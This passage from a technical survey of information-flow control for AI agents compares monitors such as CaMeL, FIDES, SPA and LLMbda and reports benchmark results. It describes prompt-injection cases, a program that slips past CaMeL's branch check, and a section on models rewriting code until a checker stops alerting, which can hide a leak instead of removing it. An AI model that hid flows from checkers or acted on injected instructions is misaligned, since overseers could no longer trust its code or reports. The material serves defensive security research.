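Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and found a much lower rate when its policies were enforced. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. The identical results suggest that the policies, not the models' ability, set the limit. Garby and colleagues also cite a result for the Slack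 tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

The policy checks stopped attacks, but few attacks succeeded even without them. Among the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them. Most of the protection came from writing the plan first. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack requires a tool call or a file that the plan for that task would never include. Yet two of the five successful attacks came from this group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, which let the file's author choose among them.

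Two injections succeeded in the original evaluation of CaMeL. One was another case where the user asks the agent to pay whatever a document says, which Debenedetti and colleagues place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

AgentDojo's attacks are instructions hidden in data, so these scores are not evidence about leaks through branches. CaMeL does catch the simplest such leak. If a plan sends an email inside a branch that tests a customer's bank balance, the interpreter blocks the email because the program-counter label is secret at that point. Garby and colleagues got around this block with Fenton's example, using a variable `rich` in the role of `senior`. When the balance is above a threshold, the plan skips the assignment `rich = False`, so `rich` stays true and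 public. A final conditional tests `rich` and sends an email to the attacker, and CaMeL allows it.

An attacker would first have to get such a plan written, which is hard if the planner model reads only the user's request. The flaw mainly weakens CaMeL's guarantee, because CaMeL is supposed to constrain any program the planner model produces and it fails to constrain this short one. CaMeL has no soundness proof, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues also found simpler mistakes in the interpreter. For instance, when an untrusted value is inserted into a text template, the interpreter treats the resulting text as trusted.

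A static checker that joins the labels from both branches rejects Fenton's program without a special rule. After line 4, `junior` has the label {salary} if the branch ran and {} if it did not, so the checker continues with the join, {salary}. The condition on line 5 therefore raises the program-counter label to {salary}. After line 6, joining the two possible labels of `senior` also gives {salary}, which exceeds the ceiling of {} on line 7. The rejection reveals nothing about any employee because it comes before the script has read a record.

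### Blocking the assignment

A monitor can prevent the leak without examining the other branch, but only by stopping more programs. Austin and Flanagan (2009) proposed a way to do this, now known as the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*. If a program tries to assign to a public variable while the program-counter label is secret, the monitor stops the run instead of raising the variable's label. Garby and colleagues build the rule into LLMbda, their language for agents.

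The rule stops Fenton's script at line 4 if the salary is 120,000, but lets it finish and post "false" if the salary is 90,000. The benefits firm can still tell the two cases apart because it receives a message only in the second. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak because it ignores what an observer learns when a run gets stuck. The leak is limited to one bit if nobody reruns the script, but CaMeL's retry loop starts a new attempt after a failure.

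The cost is that the rule also stops harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, give an example that translates to the payroll script as follows:

```
band = "standard"
if salary > 100000:
    band = "senior"
band = "undisclosed"
post(benefits_site, band)
```

The firm always receives "undisclosed", but the monitor stops the script for every employee who earns more than 100,000. It would do the same if the script posted nothing and only wrote the pay band to a confidential report, because the rule applies at the assignment, wherever the data goes next. A static checker with changing labels accepts both versions.

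Austin and Flanagan's later paper relaxes the rule by adding a third label for "partially leaked" data, which holds secret information but might have been labeled public in another run. A program may assign and overwrite such data, so the script above now finishes. The program still may not branch on the data, so Fenton's script stops at line 5 instead of line 4. Every run that finishes under the original rule also finishes under the relaxed one.

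A programmer can avoid the remaining stops with an upgrade annotation, an instruction that makes a variable secret before the program reaches a secret condition. If annotations make `junior` and `senior` secret at the start of Fenton's script, both variables carry the label {salary} whichever branches run, and the monitor blocks the post at line 7 for every employee.

Writing these annotations by hand is tedious, so Birgisson and colleagues find them by testing the monitored program on random inputs. Each time the monitor stops the program, they insert an annotation that prevents the same stop. Poor test coverage can't cause a leak, because the monitor stays in place for the real runs, but some of those runs will stop. Once the tests have found all the necessary annotations, the monitor is at least as accurate as a static analysis with changing labels.

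### Why no cleverer monitor will do

Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, proved that a purely dynamic monitor cannot catch Fenton's leak without also stopping some harmless programs. They define a purely dynamic monitor as one that examines neither code the program has not reached nor the branch a run did not take. Such a monitor can't both guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference and accept, unmodified, every program accepted by Hunt and Sands's standard static checker, which allows labels to change.

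The proof uses a version of Fenton's example and two harmless variants of it. In payroll terms:

- Delete line 6. The script now always posts "true", and the static checker accepts it, so a monitor as permissive as the checker must accept it too. Consider its run with a salary of 120,000. The full script takes the same path for that salary, because it skips line 6 anyway. A monitor that ignores skipped branches can't tell the two runs apart, so it must also let the full script post "true".
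- Restore line 6 and delete line 4. The script now always posts "false", and the static checker accepts it. Consider its run with a salary of 90,000. The full script would skip line 4 for that salary, so the monitor must also let the full script post "false".

The monitor has allowed both runs of the leaking script. The argument uses only assignments, conditionals and one output, so it still holds if the language has more features.

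A monitor's designer has three choices. The monitor can miss some leaks, as CaMeL does. It can stop some runs that a static checker would have approved, as the no-sensitive-upgrade rule does. Or it can analyze the branch not taken, which makes it partly static. The problem is easy to overlook. While working on the proof, Russo and Sabelfeld found the same leak in a formal account of trust in data that Ørbæk had published in 1995. They left open how many useful programs this affects in practice.

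### FIDES

Costa and colleagues avoid the dilemma by aiming for a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, in FIDES, their system for agents. A monitor can check explicit secrecy from a single run because the property does not depend on the paths not taken. Both runs of Fenton's script satisfy it, since each reduces to a few assignments of constants followed by a post.

In FIDES, the planner model chooses each tool call based on the results of earlier ones instead of following a plan written in advance, and the surrounding loop keeps a label for the whole conversation. In a basic agent with labels, the first untrusted email makes everything after it in the conversation untrusted, and a policy that requires trusted actions then blocks most useful tools. To avoid this, FIDES puts any part of a tool's result that would raise the conversation's label into a variable and gives the planner model only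 the variable's name. The model still receives the rest of the result, such as the date of a transaction whose description is hidden.

As in the Dual LLM pattern, the planner model can pass variables to later tool calls by name and have a quarantined model read them. Each variable keeps its own label, so a policy can set different rules for each argument of a call. For example, it can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body. The planner can also read a variable itself by calling a tool that reveals the contents, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label. FIDES also has an optional exemption for answers that can take only a few values.

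In their security result, Costa and colleagues describe what such a monitor can enforce as explicit secrecy combined with safety properties. A safety property is a rule that a single run can break at an identifiable point, such as "never make a payment after opening a web page". For secrecy, they apply Schoepe and colleagues' definition to the tools' stored data, which serves as both input and output. Querying the model leaves this data unchanged, and each tool call changes it according to the tool's code and arguments. Costa and colleagues assume the model is deterministic, so the same conversation always produces the same reply.

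One of their examples shows a leak that this property doesn't cover. A user asks the agent to look through recent emails and create a calendar event if someone has requested a meeting. Anyone who can see the calendar can tell from the presence or absence of a new event whether there was a request. The skipped tool call leaks information in the same way as the skipped assignment in Fenton's script.

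On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the benchmark's strongest attack. Without policy checks, a basic agent fell for 152 injections and FIDES for 21, after they had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. With policy checks, neither fell for any. AgentDojo still counted three successes against FIDES, but these were cases such as a harmless Slack message that the policy allowed. FIDES's advantage over a basic agent with the same kind of checks is that it gets more done, as the share of tasks completed without attacks shows:

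| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES does worse on travel because many travel tools are allowed to run in untrusted conversations, so hiding data brings little benefit, and because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the other failures are intended results of the policy, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

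The perfect security score depends on how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack in the benchmark could arrive through a field marked as trusted. Someone labelling a real mailbox would not have a list of the fields that attackers will use.

### What a monitor can accept

The comparison also runs the other way. A monitor has the actual values and the branch that the program took, so it can accept runs of programs that a static checker has to reject. Suppose a script logs the full record only in test mode:

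```
if test_mode:
    log(salary)
else:
    log("done")
```

A static checker rejects the script because of its second line, while a monitor stops only the runs with test mode on. A monitor never stops the payroll program that posts salaries in months after December, though no static checker of Denning's kind can approve it.

Russo and Sabelfeld give an example in which every line runs. A loop repeatedly prints a counter, and on its last pass it stores a secret in the counter after printing and then exits. The program never prints the secret. A static checker gives the counter one label for all passes, so it treats the counter as secret from the start and rejects the program. The monitor raises the label only after the final print, so it allows every print.

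For agents, the most useful advantage of a monitor may be that it can handle labels that depend on the data. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a web page contains parts that a map service may read and parts that it may not, and the program fetches a part by an identifier computed at run time. In general, a static checker can't determine which part the program will fetch, whereas a monitor can read the label on the part that arrives. A mailbox poses the same problem, because every email has its own set of permitted readers. FIDES derives this set from the sender and recipients when the agent opens the email. A static checker can't determine before the run which emails the agent will open, so it must either give the whole mailbox one strict label or leave the decision until the run.

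A static checker rejects a bad plan before the agent acts on it, whereas a monitor may not stop the agent until it has sent half its messages.

### Hybrids

A hybrid monitor runs the program but also examines code that the run skips. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) traces the approach to a 2006 proposal by Le Guernic and colleagues and lists later versions for C, Haskell and JavaScript.

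Russo and Sabelfeld describe a general design in which the monitor scans the branch not taken whenever the program branches on a secret. When the conditional ends, the monitor raises the labels of the variables that branch could have assigned. In Fenton's script with a salary of 90,000, the program skips line 4, but the scan finds `junior` there and the monitor raises its label to {salary}. The condition on line 5 is now secret, so `senior` gets the label {salary} on line 6. With a salary of 120,000, the program skips line 6, but the scan finds `senior` there and the monitor raises its label. The monitor refuses the post in both runs, so the refusal reveals nothing about the salary either.

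The monitor doesn't scan anything after a condition on public data, so it keeps its advantage on scripts like the one with a test mode. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that monitors of this design are sound for termination-insensitive noninterference. They also proved that these monitors accept every program that the static checker accepts, and some that it rejects.

When the monitor finds a forbidden output, it can drop the output or send a default value instead of stopping the program. But sending a default from inside a secret branch would leak information, since an observer could see that a message had arrived. Le Guernic and colleagues' design therefore drops outputs inside secret branches and sends defaults elsewhere.

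In a small language, scanning a skipped branch means listing the variables it assigns. In a larger language, the branch may call functions or change objects through other variables, so the monitor needs the same pointer analysis and call graph that make static checkers unreliable. But it needs them only for branches that depend on secrets, which may be a small part of the program.

Other hybrids handle code that arrives during the run. *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (2009) does as much of the analysis as possible before the run and leaves small checks for the code that arrives later. On large real websites, these checks were orders of magnitude faster than analysing all the code. *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* combines a monitor with static analysis of new code when the program generates it. This covers cases such as a web page that fetches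 new map code whenever the user moves the map.

Hybrid monitors suit CaMeL better than FIDES. CaMeL has the whole plan before the first tool runs, so its interpreter could scan a skipped branch or check the complete plan in advance. In FIDES, the loop's code is available, but the planner model decides what to do one step at a time. The alternative to a given tool call is whatever the model would have done with different data, and that isn't written down anywhere for a hybrid monitor to scan.

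## Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

A taint checker works from a program's text and a policy, so its result doesn't depend on who wrote the program. If the checker is sound, a program it approves has no flow that the policy forbids, even if a careless model or a spy wrote it. Kishor and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they let a language model guess flow summaries, then prove the guesses.

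People have long used the method to check code from authors they don't trust. *Sharing Mobile Code Securely With Information Flow Control* (Arden, George and colleagues, 2012) describes a platform on which machines download and run each other's code. One example is an app that plots a user's friends on a map. The app needs the friends' locations and has to contact an outside map service, but nobody involved trusts its developer. The user's machine therefore checks the labels in the app's source code when loading it, and refuses the app if a friend's location could reach someone who isn't allowed to see it.

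A taint checker's approval means the same thing whoever wrote the code, though a hostile author is more likely than a careless one to use flows the checker doesn't track. The author can also matter in ways the soundness proofs don't cover.

### Secrets in the program text

Suppose a payroll clerk asks a model for a script to test the connection to the benefits firm, and pastes in Ann's record to show the format. The model writes:

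```
sample = 120000
post(benefits_site, sample)
```

The number is Ann's salary. The script never calls `read_record`, so it contains no source, and the checker labels the constant {}. The ceiling on `post` is also {}, so the script passes and the firm receives the salary.

The checker has made no mistake by its own definition. Noninterference compares two runs of one program, and this program posts 120000 whatever the payroll database contains. The leak happened earlier, when the secret influenced which program the model wrote. Let *A*(*s*) be the program that an author writes after seeing the secret *s*. Protecting a secret that the author has seen requires more than noninterference, namely that

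Out(*A*(*s₁*), *m₁*) = Out(*A*(*s₂*), *m₂*),

for any two starting states *m₁* and *m₂* that differ only in their secrets, *s₁* and *s₂*. With a salary of 90,000 the model would have written a different constant, so the equation fails although each script satisfies noninterference. (For a model that picks its words at random, the comparison is between probabilities of outputs.)

Human programmers also write code that leaks sensitive data, most often passwords and access keys. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the lines added by pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. He found hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of requests from five AI agents and 2.2% of requests from people. The rate for one of the agents, Claude Code, was 3.3%, but that is about eight requests out of 241, and its requests were much longer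 than the others. GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect such leaks, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

So the evidence doesn't show that models in general are worse than people at this. It also covers only secrets with a recognisable form, because Kraishan used text patterns to find them. A pattern that finds access keys will not identify 120000 as somebody's salary.

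One remedy is to keep secrets away from the AI that writes the code. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent system that stores results from one request for use in later ones. The planner model receives the format and a short description of each stored result, but never its value. A later plan that uses the value must include a step to retrieve it, and the retrieved value keeps its original label.

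Hiding values from the planner model can reduce the share of tasks completed. When Girrens and Wang showed it the values in one experiment, with label checks turned off, the share rose from 62.5% to 65.9% overall and from 56.2% to 81.3% on banking tasks, but fell on travel tasks. The planner model also retrieved stored results slightly less often. They point out that a model that can see a value can copy it into the plan as a constant, and the copy would lose the stored label.

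The other remedy is to label the program text itself. SPA gives every constant in a plan the label of the user's request, and uses the same label as the initial program-counter label. In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues run any model-written code under the label of the conversation that produced it. If that conversation contains Ann's record, labeled {salary}, then `sample` is also labeled {salary} and the post fails.

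Labelling only the constants would not be enough. An author who knows the salary could reveal something about it by choosing which of two public variables to post, without using any constant. Raising the program-counter label covers this case because it treats every statement as depending on what the author knew.

But it also blocks a lot of harmless code. Once the clerk has pasted in the record, even `log("connected")` fails, because the program-counter label {salary} exceeds the log's ceiling of {name}. Arden and colleagues' platform applies the same rule to confidential code, and anyone who wants to publish the code's results has to declassify them, which means deliberately lowering their secrecy label. Keeping the record out of the conversation is usually the better choice. Neither remedy covers a secret the model memorised in training, since no label on the conversation would record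 it.

Constants raise the same problem for integrity. Arden and colleagues give the example of a downloaded method that sets the user's password to the fixed word "init". An ordinary label check accepts the assignment because it treats constants as trusted. Their platform joins the code provider's label into the program-counter label, so code from an untrusted provider can't assign to a trusted variable. A model that has read a hostile email could write the attacker's account number into a payment script as a constant, and an ordinary label check would trust it like any other constant.

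### When the program breaks the checker's assumptions

A soundness proof assumes that the program behaves as the rules of its language describe. In C and C++, a memory error can break this assumption. Consider three lines of C++:

```
char greeting[8] = "Welcome";
int salary = read_salary();
log(greeting[i]);
```

A taint checker approves the third line because the character it logs is labelled public. But the array has only eight places, numbered 0 to 7. If `i` is 8 or more, the program reads past the end of the array and may log part of the salary, depending on how the compiler arranged memory. No label follows the salary, because it reaches the log without an assignment or a branch. Writing past the end of an array can do more damage. It can replace the address that the program posts to, or make the machine run instructions in an order that the source code doesn't contain, so that a proof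 about the source code no longer describes what the machine does.

If models made such errors more often than people, the same approval would give less assurance about their code. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares 8,918 C++ programs written for 851 programming-contest problems. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote 7,223 of them and people wrote the rest. Mahmud and colleagues ran two static analysers on all the programs. If a program compiled and tests existed for it, they also ran it with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler inserts to report memory errors and similar violations as they happen.

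| | Programs by the three models | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the static analyser cppcheck | 34–46% | 45% |
| Flagged by the static analyser clang-tidy | 28–34% | 59% |
| Violation when run | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Signed integer overflow | 5.05% | 0.66% |
| Heap buffer overflow | 2.39% | 0.24% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.78% | 1.20% |

The static analysers rated the models' code no worse than the human code, but the sanitizers found violations in it 3.6 times as often. The odds of a violation were still about twice as high for the models' code (odds ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03) after adjusting for the share of tests each program passed and for many programs solving the same problem.

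The most common violation, signed integer overflow, happens when a calculation exceeds the largest number a variable can hold. The C++ rules leave its effects undefined, so it undermines a proof even though it isn't a memory error. Heap buffer overflows, which can overwrite other data, were ten times as frequent in the models' code as in the human code, but out-of-bounds reads, as in the greeting example, were less frequent in the models' code.

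The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the human programs were solutions that the contests had accepted, while the models' programs were first attempts, and most of them failed some tests. Among programs that passed every test, violations were rarer in the models' code, at 14 of 764 programs against 27 of 748 human ones. These programs are closer to the code a company would merge, although few of the models' programs passed every test. Results from a bounded model checker, a tool that searches all inputs up to a limit on loop length, also favoured the models, but it reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about frontier models, and the three models they tested are well behind the current ones.

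The study is therefore better evidence about checkers than about who or what wrote the code. Cppcheck and clang-tidy mostly reported code quality issues, and a low warning count was little indication of whether a program was memory-safe. Neither is a taint checker, but a C++ taint checker that assumes memory safety can't detect memory errors either.

Other assumptions may fail less often in AI-written code. Kraishan found `eval` and similar constructs, which most checkers can't follow, in 0.2% of the agents' pull requests and 0.8% of the human ones. If a tool enforces an assumption, it holds whether an AI or a person wrote the code. For example, Java and Python check array bounds as the program runs, and a checker can refuse any program that calls `eval`.

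### Revising until the checker is silent

A human programmer who gets an alert usually fixes the code and submits it again. A model can do this dozens of times in a few minutes, and whether that is safe depends on the checker.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of a model's attempts at a task are free of leaks and pass the check, 2% leak but pass because of a gap in the checker, and the checker rejects the rest. With one attempt per task, 2% of tasks end with an approved program that leaks. If the model keeps making fresh attempts until one passes, that rises to 2/62, or 3.2%. On tasks that are harder to do without leaking, where only 1% of attempts are clean and 2% leak but pass, one attempt still produces an approved leak on 2% of tasks, but unlimited attempts produce one on two tasks out of three. If a task can't be done without a forbidden flow, every program that passes leaks.

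A sound checker rejects all code that leaks, so a model can't get leaking code past it by trying repeatedly, though the attempts may waste time.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the last. A model that reads the alerts can do better or worse than the figures suggest. It may remove the forbidden flow, or it may rewrite the code so that the checker no longer detects the flow. Both make the alert disappear, and if the model's only goal is an approved program, nothing in the process favours removing the flow over hiding it. The model can hide the flow without intending to deceive.

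Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, calls the planner model only once per request. If the plan fails the check, the request fails and the model gets no feedback. They explain that otherwise a model could keep changing an unsafe plan in response to the checker until it was accepted. The drawback is that many requests fail. In their main single-request test with label checks, about 53% of plans failed the check. TACIT, a system in which agents write code in a restricted form of Scala, instead returns compile errors to the model so it can try again, which is reasonable to the extent that its type system is sound.

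A check before the run only needs to be sound, because its verdict depends on the code, the policy and the labels, not on the secret values. A runtime monitor's verdict can depend on those values, so a retry loop like CaMeL's can leak a whole secret one bit at a time, as Garby and colleagues point out.

### Analyser feedback in practice

Feedback loops of this kind are now standard in coding agents. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes checks that run by default on code from its own Copilot agent and from agents such as Claude and Codex. One of these checks is CodeQL, which can trace tainted data across functions. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request. For alerts in existing code, GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a fix and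 reruns the analysis that raised the alert to confirm that the alert is gone. The fix has to pass this test before a person reviews it.

GitHub says the checks on Copilot's code have prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. It doesn't say how many changes it checked, or how many of the findings came from CodeQL rather than from the accompanying scans for exposed keys and vulnerable dependencies.

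Studies of public projects show that agents' work contains the flaws taint checkers look for. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 security-related pull requests from more than 33,000 and found recurring injection and path traversal flaws, in which untrusted text ends up in a command or a file path. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. Writing sensitive information to a log, the flaw on line 4 of the payroll script, was among the weaknesses that the accepted requests most often introduced or fixed. Neither study reports how often a taint checker's alerts on AI-written changes were correct, or how many leaks it missed.

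The best evidence on what models do with alerts comes from Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They compared seven strategies, including a baseline with no guidance, on three models and three sets of Python tasks. In two of the strategies, the analyser Semgrep runs after every line the model writes. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code, shows the model the alert and lets it continue. Other strategies have the model rewrite a finished program repeatedly, with or without an analyser. Lunghi and colleagues judged the results with security tests on one set of tasks, live attacks on another and a language-model judge on the third.

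On SecEvalPlus, the set with security tests, 62% to 87% of the working programs the models wrote without guidance were insecure. Semgrep and a second analyser, Bandit, flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs, so correctly fixing every alert would still have left about 95% of them insecure.

RiskyPy, the set with the language-model judge, should have suited the method best, because its makers chose tasks on which analysers raise alerts. Four strategies that used alerts were each compared with the baseline on three models. In all 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose, by 12 to 48 percentage points, but the judge's verdicts showed a significant gain in security in only two. With Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, one strategy raised the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts from 19.2% to 47.9%, while the share that worked and were secure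 went from 34.7% to 35.2%.

Most of this gap probably comes from false alarms and failed fixes rather than hidden flaws. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the analysers flagged on RiskyPy were already secure, so removing those alerts did not make them safer, and many attempted fixes broke the program. In roughly a tenth of the cases where Semgrep had interrupted the model, the final program worked and no longer raised the alert but was still insecure. That share is an upper limit on silenced flaws, because Lunghi and colleagues also counted programs that were insecure for an unrelated reason. The judge is also imperfect. Two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with them on 28 of those 33.

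False alarms did more harm than they usually do with human programmers, who tend to ignore them. In one set of tasks, the specification required a server to accept connections from outside its own machine, which a Semgrep rule flags. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. A model that obeys every alert may therefore break programs in response to an over-approximating checker's false alarms.

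Analyser alerts during writing did help the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, raising its share of working and secure programs on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%. It reached 63.5% when it criticised and revised its own code without an analyser.

Semgrep and Bandit mostly match patterns in code, and Lunghi and colleagues ruled out CodeQL as too slow to run after every line, so a full taint checker might do better on flaws that involve data flow. For any checker with known gaps, it would still be worth measuring how well its alerts reflect the code's security. One way is to run a second analyser whose alerts the model never receives, and see whether its findings fall along with the first one's. The second analyser has to be of a different kind from the first. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns, and on RiskyPy their alerts rose and fell together whichever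 one was guiding the model.

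## What happens to the analysis when a program calls a language model?

Code that a model wrote is ordinary text by the time a checker reads it. An agent is harder to analyse because its model keeps making decisions while the program runs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with traditional software, whose developers fix most of the workflow in advance. An agent's model can choose which steps to take, which tools to use and which stored notes to consult, based on what it has just read.

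Most of the resulting problems are familiar ones. The features that make ordinary programs hard to check each have a counterpart in an agent:

| Ordinary program | Agent | What a checker can't know before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic dispatch: a value decides which function a call runs | The model names the next tool | Which sink will receive the data |
| `eval` | The program runs code that the model has just written | What the code does |
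| A library whose code the checker can't read | The model call | Which inputs affect the reply |
| Storage shared between parts of a program | The conversation, files and saved memory | What a later step will read |

The developer normally gives the agent a fixed list of tools, so a checker can over-approximate the choice of tool by assuming that the model may call any of them. The checker has no such list for code that the model writes during the run.

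A model call is harder to analyze than an ordinary library whose code the analysis can't read. Kishor and colleagues could prove a flow summary for a Go function by tracing data through its body, but a language model has billions of numerical weights and no program text that relates its inputs to its output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing analyses either ignore what happens inside the call, which loses every flow through it, or mark the whole output as tainted. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a static tool for Python agents that marks the output, treating the value a model call returns as a new source of untrusted data. This helps find model output that reaches `eval`, but it does not record that the prompt contained a salary. The tool also follows data only within a single function.

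### The join rule

Suppose a checker knows nothing about a model except what goes into it. Write the call as reply = *M*(*u₁*, …, *uₙ*), where the inputs are all the items in the model's context: the user's request, earlier messages, tool results and the tool descriptions. *M* could be a function that copies *u₁* into the reply, or one that copies *u₂*, and so on. A label that is correct for every possible *M* therefore has to include the label of every input. With *pc* for the program-counter label and ⊔ for the join, the rule is

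label(reply) = *pc* ⊔ label(*u₁*) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*uₙ*).

To be sound, the analysis must give the output of the model *M* a label at least as restrictive as the combined labels of all its inputs. If it left out any input's label, it would miss the flow when *M* copies that input. The rule also covers implicit flows inside the model. If *M* answers "senior" or "standard" depending on a salary, the answer carries the salary's label even though neither word came from the record.

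The rule for actions follows from how the analysis treats branches. When a model replies with a tool call, the surrounding program in effect runs a conditional. For example, if the reply names `post`, the program calls `post` with the given arguments. The condition carries the reply's label, so the call does too, even if its arguments are harmless.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows why the action needs a label. A personal assistant has access to a man's health records. His ex-wife puts a mixture of true and invented entries on a shared page and asks the assistant to delete those that don't match the records. The assistant deletes the invented entries, which confirms the ones that remain. A filter that searches outgoing text for medical details would find none, because the assistant wrote nothing. Under the join rule, every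 deletion carries the label of the records because the model had read them, so a policy on the shared page can block it.

Costa and colleagues use the join rule in FIDES and describe it as sound but possibly "overly conservative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through models an open problem and treats the union of the input labels as the only safe assumption for now.

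### Label creep in four messages

Suppose a payroll clerk gives an assistant two unrelated jobs. The ceiling for `post`, which sends messages to the benefits firm, is still {}.

| Message | Content | Conversation's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk | Tell me Ann's pay band, and tell the benefits firm that we're closed on Friday | {} |
| 2. Model | Calls `read_record` for Ann | {} |
| 3. Tool | Returns Ann's name and a salary of 120,000 | {name, salary} |
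| 4. Model | Calls `post` with "We're closed on Friday" | {name, salary} |

The assistant can't send the notice, because the call in message 4 carries {name, salary}. If the model had sent the notice before opening the record, the same call would have passed. From message 3 onwards, the assistant can't even write "done" to the staff log, because the log's ceiling is {name}. The join never removes a category, so the conversation's label can only grow. This is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until almost nothing is permitted.

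The rejection is probably a false alarm, but the checker can't prove that. The model could have sent the notice only because Ann earns more than 100,000, or it could have encoded that fact by writing "closed" instead of "shut".

Ending the conversation doesn't solve the problem if the agent keeps notes. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that stores a label with each file after a command ends and joins it into the label of any later command that reads the file. Without this, a salary could lose its secret label if the agent saved it to a file and read it back in a later conversation. But each file has only one label, so a single secret line causes the whole file to be treated as secret.

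Labels also spread between agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of agents that remember everything they receive and never lower a label. Across 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, it measures the share of calls that are labelled, meaning that they introduce sensitive data or run after the agent has received some. Labels spread least when agents could message each other directly, because a sensitive message sent through an intermediary labels the intermediary too. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central coordinator than when agents messaged each other directly. Larger teams and limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented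 it. The simulation involves no language model and only counts labels, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

### Forking a conversation

LLMbda, the agent language by Garby and colleagues, builds the join rule into its definition and gives programmers a way to limit label creep. A running LLMbda program has a conversation, which is a list of messages with one label for the whole list. Four operations act on it:

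- `send` adds a message, and the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the message's label.
- `recv` gets the model's reply, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code under the conversation's label. (A plain number or string is code that returns itself.)
- `fork` evaluates an expression on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original. Only the expression's value survives, together with its label.
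- `clear` empties the conversation and resets its label to the current program-counter label.

With `fork`, the payroll assistant can do both of its jobs. In the notation of the payroll script, with `ask` for sending a prompt and getting the reply:

```
band = fork(ask("Which pay band is this?", read_record("Ann")))
notice = ask("Write a notice that we're closed on Friday")
post(benefits_site, notice)
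```

Ann's record enters only the copy of the conversation. `band` has the label {name, salary}, but the main conversation still has the label {} when the model writes the notice, so the post passes the check. If the programmer also clears the copy before asking the question, the model reads the record without any of the earlier conversation, which makes it a quarantined model. A program can then use the Dual LLM pattern where it needs to, whereas CaMeL and FIDES build the pattern into their architecture.

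A conversation can leak a secret through a branch, just as a variable can. Suppose a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret salary exceeds 100,000, the program then tells the model that *x* is true. Either way, it ends by asking for *x*. LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to the conversation and stops the program when it tries to send the second message from inside the branch that depends on the salary. CaMeL's interpreter leaks because it has no such rule for variables.

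### Noninterference when the model picks words at random

Noninterference for ordinary programs is defined by comparing the outputs of two runs. When a program calls a language model, two runs from the same starting point can differ by chance, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities.

Suppose an observer may see anything labelled *m* or below, and two starting points, each consisting of a program and a conversation, differ at most in values that the observer can't see. Let *μ₀*(*q*) be the probability that a run from the first starting point finishes with *q* as the visible part of its result, and let *μ₁*(*q*) be the same probability for the second. For each starting point, these probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run gets stuck or never ends.

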